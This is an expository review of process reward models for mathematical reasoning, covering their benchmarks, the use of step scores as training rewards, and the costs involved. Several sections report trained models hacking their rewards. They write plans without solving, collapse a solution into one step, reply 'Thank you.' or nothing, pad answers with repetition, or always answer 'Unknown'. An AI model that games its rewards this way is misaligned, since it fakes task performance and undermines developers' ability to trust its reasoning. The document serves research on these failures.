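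The solutions in ProcessBench are short by current standards. Only 7.5% of its faulty Omni-MATH solutions have 15 steps or more, so a good result is weak evidence of how well a scorer handles long explanations with backtracking and self-correction.

### Separating the kinds of error

A single F1 doesn't show which errors a scorer misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen kind. The result is 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the edits. The nine categories fall into three groups:

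- **Simplicity** covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- **Soundness** covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules from another field that don't apply, and falsehoods that the solution states with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity** covers missing premises and subtly altered statements. It also includes several correct solutions to the same problem, all of which should pass.

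The overall score combines performance on wrong and correct steps. Random guessing gets 50.0, people get 83.8, and the original Math-Shepherd scorer got 47.0. Many scorers are strongly biased towards accepting steps. One 8-billion-parameter model accepted 95.0% of the correct steps but caught only 13.0% of the wrong ones.

The simplicity results need some care because PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error. Open step scorers averaged 50.5 on redundant steps, against 80.2 for people. But a scorer that measures validity should pass "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each" however often the solution repeats it. A low score may only mean that the scorer and the benchmark are based on different definitions of a good step.

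### Recent results

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest PRMBench score in the table below. Its scorer reads the whole solution, including the steps after the one it is judging, and its own verdicts on earlier steps. It then writes out four checks: whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it helps answer the question, and whether it is valid in itself.

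| Scorer | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained on PRM800K (2024) | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o as judge (2024) | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini as judge (2024) | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| Largest GenPRM, eight checks per step (2026) | 82.6 | – |
| GPRM, 14B (2026) | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| People | – | 83.8 |

The highest ProcessBench figure belongs to o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, and current models probably do better. GPRM's comparisons on these two benchmarks include no general-purpose model newer than 2024, so they don't show how a trained scorer compares with current general-purpose models. They also leave out the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, which beats GPRM on ProcessBench. The paper's claimed 5.4-point lead on ProcessBench is over an older 7-billion-parameter scorer, and the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM in the same table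 trails GPRM by only 1.5 points.

GPRM's lead on PRMBench is bigger, but its training may have given it an advantage on that test. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained it partly on correct solutions with deliberately inserted errors, which is how PRMBench is made. They also took hard examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, so the two sets may overlap. A developer choosing a scorer should give more weight to its results on a few hundred freshly labelled explanations, of the kind it will be used to score, than to its PRMBench result.

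### What best-of-N accuracy hides

On Omni-MATH, about half of the right answers in ProcessBench came with a wrong step, and best-of-N accuracy gives full credit for choosing those.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared a step scorer and an outcome scorer, each with 72 billion parameters. The step scorer was much better at finding errors. Its F1 score on ProcessBench was 78.3, compared with 38.9 for the outcome scorer, which judged every prefix as if it were a complete solution. But when choosing among eight solutions, the step scorer picked a right answer only slightly more often, 69.3% of the time compared with 68.9%.

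Part of the reason is that the scorers had little room to differ. A majority vote got 66.2% of the problems right, and at least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7%, so any sensible scorer has to land near that range.

Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.05 between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy. They compared only seven scorers, and the best-of-8 results all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could easily have changed the order. The result therefore doesn't prove that finding errors is irrelevant to selection, but it shows that best-of-8 is a poor way to tell step scorers apart.

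A step scorer can also turn into an outcome scorer without its developer noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that four open scorers each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The minimum and the product of the step scores depend heavily on the lowest score, so selection with these scorers depended largely on the final answer. The scorer that Jia and colleagues trained with a maximum rule collapsed in a similar way.

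This check only works for some kinds of score. Clean-prefix scores should never rise, so even a perfect scorer will give its lowest score at the end. For these scores, it is better to check whether the score drops at the known error or only at the answer.

### Editing explanations to test for dependence

To test whether a scorer connects the steps, a developer can change one thing in an explanation and predict how that should affect the scores. The prediction depends on what the score means, so the developer has to decide that before the test.

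**Swapping a step.** The two correct solutions to the coat problem define $x$ differently, so swapping their last lines makes both wrong. Suppose a scorer gives each original a total of 1.90 and each hybrid 1.85. The additivity difference from the coat example is 1.90 − 1.85 − 1.85 + 1.90 = 0.10, so the mismatch barely affects the scores. If the scorer gave the mismatched lines 0 instead of about 0.95, the difference would be 1.90.

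The test needs a control in which the developer swaps lines between two solutions that define $x$ in the same way. The scores should hardly change. If they fall as much as in the original test, the scorer is probably reacting to a change of style.

The step replacement Lee and colleagues tried was too crude to show whether a scorer would catch a single mismatched line. PRMBench's category for contradictory steps comes closer to testing this. In that category, people scored 85.0, the best model in the original tests scored 72.3, and GPRM scored 76.1.

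**Deleting a premise** should lower the score of a step that depends on it. For example, without the line defining $x$, nobody can verify "the answer is $x/1.1$". The deleted line must contain something that the question doesn't already supply, or the remaining solution is still sound. On PRMBench's missing premises, people scored 81.6, the best of the original models scored 63.3, and GPRM scored 65.9, its lowest result outside the simplicity group.

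A tester can change a pivotal value, for example by changing "4 × 6 = 24 tables" to "4 × 6 = 26 tables" and leaving the next line, "24 × 5 = 120", alone. The second line now uses a number that the solution hasn't established, so its score should fall under both a validity reading and a clean-prefix reading. If the tester also changes the second line to "26 × 5 = 130", its validity score should recover, but its clean-prefix score should stay low because the first line is still wrong.

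Careless edits can spoil this test by introducing a second error or an odd phrase. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose strict rules for edits. An edit may change only one claim and, by default, at most a fifth of the step's text. It must keep the units and the type of claim, and it mustn't give away the expected answer. A symbolic checker or two independent validators must approve it before anyone sees its effect, so that testers can't keep only the edits that worked.

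One method tries to catch silent failures, where a solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. For example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The solution miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and gives the correct profit of $15. The method edits the pivotal steps, has a model read the altered solution, and measures whether the model's answer changes in the predicted direction. It combines this result with the validity of the steps, the agreement among 16 sampled answers, and the similarity of the reasoning behind the most common answer to give a score out of 100. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so strong agreement can't make up for invalid steps.

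This is still only a proposal, as the July 2026 paper plans a study of 2,400 solutions but reports no results. Its planning figures suggest that many solutions could go without a score. If 55% of edits pass the rules and a solution needs two valid ones, trying three edits per solution leaves 42.5% of solutions without a score, and trying five leaves 13.1%.

The method could also penalize good explanations. If a solution reaches 120 by two independent routes, changing one may not change the answer, and the method would score this as weak support.

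One test is to reorder steps that don't use each other's results, such as three separate conversions from inches. If the scorer's input includes the earlier steps, each step's score may change slightly in its new position, but the score of the whole solution should stay about the same. Rewording a solution without changing its meaning gives a useful measure of how much the score varies from noise alone. The premise links of Mukherjee and colleagues could help identify which steps are safe to move.

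A step scorer may give longer solutions lower scores without being biased against length, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. In ProcessBench, incorrect MATH solutions average 6.8 steps and correct ones 6.0. A plot of score against length should therefore separate correct and incorrect solutions and compare problems of similar difficulty. Adding a few true restatements to the same solution is a cleaner test, since only the length changes.

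Developers can also vary how much of the explanation the scorer sees, without changing the explanation. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that without the later steps, their scorer located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. When it saw the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. They attribute most of this drop to detours that later steps show to be useful. A scorer that sees the ending may also use the final answer as a clue. Either way, a search that uses such a scorer must complete every candidate before scoring it, which takes more computation.

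### Evidence from outside mathematics

Scorers for other subjects often have no final answer to check against. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level checking on written laboratory procedures. Its test set has 2,649 procedures with 11,701 steps, of which 11.5% are wrong. A scorer that called every step correct would therefore be 88.5% accurate.

They also report an F1, defined as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the scorer flags), which differs from the F1 in ProcessBench. Their scorer had a precision of 85.0% and a recall of 70.3%, for an F1 of 76.9. VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues built for biology and many other subjects, had an F1 of 39.7, and its accuracy of 82.2% was lower than if it had labelled every step correct. The best general-purpose model given only a prompt had an F1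 of 57.7.

This is a reason not to assume that a scorer will transfer, even when its training covered the subject. But the comparison favours the new scorer, which was trained on errors made the same way as the test errors. Language models inserted the errors and helped to label them, so they may differ quite a lot from the mistakes people make in real procedures. The procedures also have at most seven steps, and the training comparisons come from a single run.

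The results by error type are more useful for assessing how the scorer handles dependence between steps. Some steps were wrong because they needed something that no earlier step had provided. The scorer found and correctly classified only 49.0% of these, and its F1 for them was 60.0, against 84.6 for inappropriate operations. The training data contained about half as many examples of unmet dependencies as of inappropriate operations, which may explain part of the gap. When Shao and colleagues showed the scorer only the steps up to the one it was judging, instead of the complete procedure, its overall F1 fell by 3.2 points.

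They also trained the scorer on pairs of procedures, one correct and the other a copy with one field changed, to give the altered step a higher error score than the original. F1 was 2.9 points higher than after the same extra training without the pairs, but only 0.5 points higher than before the extra training, so the pairs mainly prevented a decline.

GPRM transferred better when Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tried it, without further training, on records of AI agents doing simulated household tasks and online shopping, and answering general research questions. It found the earliest error in 54.0% of the records, compared with 45.0% for a debugging method based on GPT-4.1 and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

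### Diagnosing a weak scorer

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts sound solutions but misses errors | Lenient threshold, or too few convincing errors in training | Reset the threshold on separate problems; add plausible wrong solutions |
| Good best-of-N accuracy, poor ProcessBench F1 | Labels reward right answers, whatever the reasoning | Use human or judge labels, or keep the scorer for selection only |
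| Scores change only at the final answer | The step scorer has become an outcome scorer | Add labels for the first error; avoid a pure maximum rule in training |
| A mismatched step keeps its score after a swap | The scorer ignores earlier definitions | Check each step against its premises; train on matched pairs |
| Nothing changes when a premise disappears | The scorer checks only the lines that are present | Add a separate check for missing support |
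| Reordering independent steps changes the total | The scorer is sensitive to position | Train on reordered copies, or average over several orders |
| Harmless padding raises the total | The rule adds up positive scores | Use a rule that gives no credit for extra steps |
| Harmless padding lowers the total | The product counts small doubts about trivial steps | Try the minimum or the geometric mean, and check that fatal errors still show |
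| Good results in mathematics, poor ones elsewhere | Unfamiliar errors, or a threshold from another subject | Label examples from the new subject, then retrain and reset the threshold |

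## Using step scores as a training reward

A scorer has to be more robust when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used only to select the best explanation. The model's explanations change during training, so the scorer soon has to score text unlike anything in its own training data. Training also amplifies the scorer's small flaws. Suppose the scorer badly overrates a phrase that appears in one explanation in a thousand. A developer who picks the best of eight explanations will see the phrase in fewer than 1% of problems. A training run that samples 512 explanations per update has a 40% chance of sampling the phrase in any one update, and each time it does, the algorithm makes the phrase more common.

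Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on their size. If a scorer gives every line 0.1 too much, the ranking of equally long solutions stays the same, but a model in training receives an extra 0.1 for each line it adds. Developers who train models on mathematics also usually know the right answers, so a step scorer has to contribute something that checking the final answer doesn't.

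Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether learned scorers contribute anything. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One version got a reward only for right answers. Others also got the score of an outcome reward model, or the scores of a step scorer trained on rollout labels. Neither addition beat the answer check alone. The outcome reward model made almost no difference, probably because it only estimates whether the answer is right, which the check already establishes. With the step scorer, the solutions kept getting longer.

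In one example, the problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model's response began with lines such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and ended with single words and an emoji. Those last lines scored 0.12 to 0.20, but any score above zero adds to the total, which reached 146.42.

### Sum and minimum returns

Reinforcement learning algorithms judge a step by its return, which is what the explanation earns from that step onwards. The usual return is a sum,

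$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. I'll take $\gamma = 1$, so that nothing is discounted. The algorithm makes a step more likely if its return is above a baseline, such as the average for other explanations of the same problem, and less likely if it is below.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this sum for most of the reward hacking that step scorers cause. Their alternative, called PURE, replaces it with a minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward, then

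$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_T) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a solution has two good steps followed by a false one, and the scorer gives them 1, 1 and −1.

| Step | Reward | Return as a sum | Return as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With a baseline of zero, summing the step scores encourages the correct first step even though the solution fails. A model can therefore earn reward by writing openings and never attempting the part where it might go wrong. Using the minimum step score discourages all three steps equally, much as a check of the final answer would.

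If the false step comes in the middle, the rewards are 1, −1 and 1. Summing them gives returns of 1, 0 and 1, while the minimum form gives −1, −1 and 0. Under the minimum form, the model can no longer make up for an error by adding easy steps after it. However, a step that corrects the error also gets a return of 0, so this rule does little to teach recovery.

Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by changing the rewards and leaving the rest of the training code alone. Each reward becomes

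$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i,$$

and the algorithm adds up the new rewards as usual. The lowest rewards get the largest weights, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly they dominate. In the example, $\tau = 1$ turns the rewards into 0.11, 0.11 and −0.79, with returns of −0.57, −0.68 and −0.79. At $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, all three returns are −1 to many decimal places.

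A failed nine-step solution from one of their training runs shows the same pattern. The first three steps were planning, and the first error was in the fifth. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every later step had a negative return. Under the transformed rewards with $\tau = 1$, all nine returns were negative, and the fifth step had the lowest, −0.32.

### What happened when PURE trained a model

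The step scorer in these experiments was trained on PRM800K and worked well for selecting solutions. When it picked one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, 62.6% of its picks were correct, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when Cheng and colleagues used the ordinary sum of its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for right answers didn't prevent the collapse.

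Training with the minimum form stayed stable for much longer. The table gives the average scores on the five tests for three base models. For the last column, each model also got a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems.

| Base model | Before training | Answer check alone | Step scores alone | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
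| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The 49.3 appears to be an error, because that model's five listed scores average 48.3, the same as the answer check. Matching the answer check is still impressive for a method that used no correct answers during this stage of training.

The combined method's average score of 53.3 is weaker evidence for combining the rewards than it seems. Nearly all of its five-point lead over the answer check comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four tests, it leads by an average of 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which favours scores that were high by luck. The results for the two other base models are stronger evidence, because there the combined method leads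 by more than three points even without AMC23.

Models trained with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps. This is the clearest advantage in the paper, though the comparison is based on training steps rather than computation.

The minimum form also didn't stop the hacking permanently. With step scores alone, the share of right answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the reward from the scorer kept rising. Every run that relied only on step scores ended this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, repeats the diagnosis that summing the step scores is a primary cause of hacking. Summing explains the early collapse, but the later one happened with the minimum form.

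### Three kinds of hacking

Cheng and colleagues sort the hacking they saw into three kinds, each with its own cause.

**Planning without solving** comes from summing the step scores. A model asked to add three trigonometric terms wrote seven headed steps about which identities to apply and what to combine, but never put in a number. Each step sounded sensible, and none contained a calculation that the scorer could mark as wrong.

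**Writing everything as one step** comes from a badly chosen baseline. If the algorithm subtracts the average step reward of the other explanations at every step, an explanation with more steps loses more. The model learned to stop leaving blank lines, which the scorer used to separate steps. In one such solution, it calculated the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 as √545, in a single unbroken block. The correct length is 30. With only one step to score, the step scorer was again working as an outcome scorer. Calculating the baseline over tokens instead of steps removes the incentive to write fewer steps.

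Training on step scores alone most often produced a model that wrote no solution. It answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score can't reflect that nothing will follow, and a polite phrase contains no error. Cheng and colleagues consider this unavoidable with such scorers and suggest adding some checked answers or using a scorer that writes out its reasoning.

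Checking the final answer can also reward bad solutions. In a run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed within five updates after the model produced long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer and so received the full answer reward. The researchers tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

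### Keeping the total from growing with length

Gao and colleagues kept the sum but changed the rewards so that padding can't increase it. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_t' = \min(r_t - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.20 become 0, 0 and −0.70. A good step earns nothing, so the model can only gain by avoiding bad ones. The Delta method uses the difference between neighbouring scores and leaves the last step to the answer check. Most of the scores cancel when the differences are added up, so a solution with a hundred steps can't earn more than one with five. The researchers report that both methods stabilised training for Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

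Taking logarithms has a similar effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the step reward as $\log r_t$, where $r_t$ is the probability that the step is correct given everything before it. As in conditional reward modelling, no step's reward can exceed zero. But every step with $r_t$ below 1 lowers the total reward, so the shortest explanation may receive the highest total.

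Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, make this objection to using the product of the step scores as a reward, since training then pushes the model towards fewer steps. They use the geometric mean instead and multiply it by a function of the number of steps $T$:

$$R = C\,\frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{T}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1} e^{-(T/\lambda)^k} \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $k$ determine which length gets the highest reward, and $C$ sets the scale. Li and colleagues report better results than existing models on six mathematical datasets. However, the preferred length is the same for every problem. If it is eight steps, a two-line sum and a twenty-line proof both lose reward, even if those are the right lengths for their problems.

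*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites reports that some trained models add many correct but unnecessary steps, while others write hardly any. Answers did not improve in either case.

Some developers add hand-written rules to the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a single problem whose answer is 117. A solution gets 1 if it answers 117, 0.6 if it answers 118 (a known near miss), and its step score otherwise. It loses 0.3 if it repeats itself without reaching the exact answer and 0.5 if it doesn't mark its final answer properly. The repetition penalty counters models' tendency to repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. But the step scorer also detects the repetition, so this penalty relies on the model that training is already exploiting.

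### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose rewarding each step for progress, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, rather than for correctness. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even false lines on the way to a right answer, and that rewarding correctness discourages it from exploring.

For example, the chance of success in the wrong solution to the seating problem was 0.90 before the first step, 0.90 after it, 0.20 after the second step and 0 after the third.

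| Step | Progress | Sum of progress from here on |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each." | 0 | −0.90 |
| "4 × 6 = 26, so there are 26 tables." | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| "26 × 5 = 130, so 130 pupils can sit down." | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The progress column puts most of the blame on the false multiplication and none on the harmless opening. The last column loses this distinction, because a sum of differences telescopes, meaning that everything between the two ends cancels:

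$$\sum_{i=t}^{T} (q_i - q_{i-1}) = q_T - q_{t-1}.$$

$q_T$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The return is therefore the ordinary reward for the answer minus a number that was fixed before the model wrote step $t$. Subtracting it can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction.

The intermediate estimates of $q_t$ cancel even if they are badly wrong, so summed progress is hard to hack as long as a real answer check supplies the last value. For the same reason, summed progress adds, on average, no training signal beyond what the answer check provides.

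Setlur and colleagues avoid the cancellation by giving each step credit for its own progress only. But they point out that this still isn't enough if the success rates come from the model in training. The average update is then the same as with answer rewards alone. (Strictly, it points in the same direction but is longer, which a higher learning rate would also achieve.) So they measure progress with a second model, which they call the prover. The effective reward for step $t$ is

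$$q_t + \alpha\,\big(q_t^{\mu} - q_{t-1}^{\mu}\big),$$

where $q_t$ is the chance that the model in training succeeds from that point, $q_t^{\mu}$ is the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts.

A stronger prover isn't necessarily better. One possible prover is a best-of-$K$ version of the model in training, which makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. Suppose a good step raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's reward is 0.25. With 64 attempts, the prover's chance is already 0.999 before the step, so the reward is only about 0.001. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so neither's success rate separates good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues found that a moderate $K$ above 1 worked best,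 and that a prover weaker than the model in training can sometimes help it.

"Rewarding Progress" trained scorers to predict the prover's progress and used them to train Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 6% higher than with an outcome reward model, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled step scores in reinforcement learning had gained only 1 to 2%. The comparison shows that a well-chosen step reward can help, but not that the improvement justifies the computation it requires.

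### Two reports of failure

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model that learned largely from checkable answers, lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt, as Cheng and colleagues note. DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, it is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a learned scorer encourages reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered step scorers useful for reranking solutions and guiding a search.

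*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, the late-2025 paper in which no way of dividing the reasoning into steps gave a useful training signal, also reports a less well-known failure. In one of its two tasks, a model reads statements comparing the prices of dishes and must work out the price of one dish. Half of the problems lack a necessary statement, so the right answer is "Unknown". When the researchers rewarded only final answers, all three of their models learned to answer "Unknown" every time and so got exactly half of the problems right.

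None of the step rewards the researchers tried worked on either task with any of the models. Step rewards seemed likely to help because an attempt with a wrong final answer can still contain correct intermediate prices, which a program can check. The researchers tried rewarding these, and also tried scores from a language model acting as judge and scores based on the model's uncertainty. They applied the step rewards to the reasoning and the answer reward to the answer, and also tried mixing the two. Any reward that looked plausible for one task didn't suit the other.

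Adding a complete correct solution to each group of attempts during training did work. It raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the price problems from 50% to 99.3%, although two other models reached only 60.6% and 65.7%. The paper gives no figures for the step rewards, so we can't tell how close any of them came to working. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The paper is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a checkable step doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

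### Counting the cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, provide the strongest evidence against step rewards. GRPO is a common training algorithm that samples several explanations of each problem and compares their rewards. With answer rewards alone, it gives every token in an explanation the same credit,

$$A = \frac{R - \text{average } R \text{ in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of } R \text{ in the group}},$$

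where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Singh and colleagues added a reward for progress. They cut each explanation at five fixed places, had the model write four continuations from each cut, and credited each piece with the change in the success rate.

After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the extra progress reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on MATH problems than with answer rewards alone. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated, so the same token budget allowed only 50 updates with the progress reward, compared with 584 with answer rewards alone.

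Counting tokens alone exaggerates the difference, because a computer can generate continuations in large batches faster than it can train on them. So the researchers also compared accuracy after equal training time. They repeated the experiment with fewer continuations to see whether a version that needed less computation would work well enough to be useful.

| Continuations from each cut | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
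|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

Step rewards also did worse than answer rewards for the same number of tokens with three other Qwen models, on GSM8K and with longer explanations. None of the four kinds of step reward tested beat answer rewards, even with the same training time. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and comparisons in advance and ran 1,668 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

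A further experiment shows that a reward can move a model in the right direction and still reduce its accuracy. The researchers compared the direction of the updates from the progress reward with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, and the two agreed closely. After the same number of updates, the reward made little difference to accuracy at low weights but reduced it by 12.4 points at a high weight. In the high-weight run, the directions still agreed almost perfectly while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The model had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with a low weight, which suggests that the reward was reasonable but training optimized it too far.

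These results apply most directly to step rewards estimated from continuations by the model in training. Setlur and colleagues expect such rewards to leave the average update unchanged. The most they can offer is less noise, and Singh and colleagues found that this took too much compute to be worthwhile. In the results described here, Singh and colleagues didn't test progress measured by a separate prover, and a scorer trained on human labels needs only one pass over each explanation. PURE would be worth testing under the same rules.

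Choosing better problems improved training with less compute. Singh and colleagues used a small predictor to pick problems that the model would solve about half the time, since a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail provides no training signal. With the same number of tokens, this gained 1.7 points with one model and 0.8 with another. Even these gains were modest, and doubling the initial learning rate achieved nearly as much.

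A program can also compute step rewards exactly, without continuations or a learned scorer. Palandye and colleagues studied rewards of this kind, computed for instance by evaluating the intermediate arithmetic. These rewards take little compute and leave no learned scorer for the model to exploit. *RLVP* (2026), which deals with AI agents that use tools, calls most learned step rewards "fragile under optimization pressure" and prefers penalties that a program can verify. For example, an agent can lose reward for skipping a required tool call, without a model judging its reasoning.

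*VeriGate* (2026) falls between the two camps. It accepts that step scores can help with credit assignment, but treats the answer check as more reliable and looks for ways to add step scores to GRPO without weakening that check. In line with this, Cheng and colleagues found that a few hundred checked answers did more to prevent hacking than any change to the step rewards.

### Whether to reward the written reasoning at all

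Even if a step reward raised accuracy at no extra cost, it would still be unclear whether developers should reward a model for how its reasoning reads.

Lightman and colleagues thought that step scores should be used as a training reward. Process supervision, they wrote, "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought" and doesn't use outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour. They also argued that safety methods often make a model less capable, which discourages developers from using them, but that process supervision made the model more capable in their experiments. However, they only trained reward models and used them to select solutions. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how training a model on step scores affects its reasoning.

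The main objection to using step scores as a reward is that they are based on the text, not the computation behind it. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks sound may improve its reasoning, or it may improve only the written explanation while the computation stays the same, and the scorer can't distinguish between these outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. People could then learn less from the text about how the model reached its answer than they could before training.

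How much this matters depends on what the written reasoning is for. If it is part of the product, as in a worked solution for a student, the developer has good reason to reward clear and valid steps. If people want to read it as evidence of what the model is doing, rewarding its appearance can make it less reliable. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. Using step scores to choose among finished explanations doesn't put the same pressure on the model, unless the developer then trains it on the chosen explanations.
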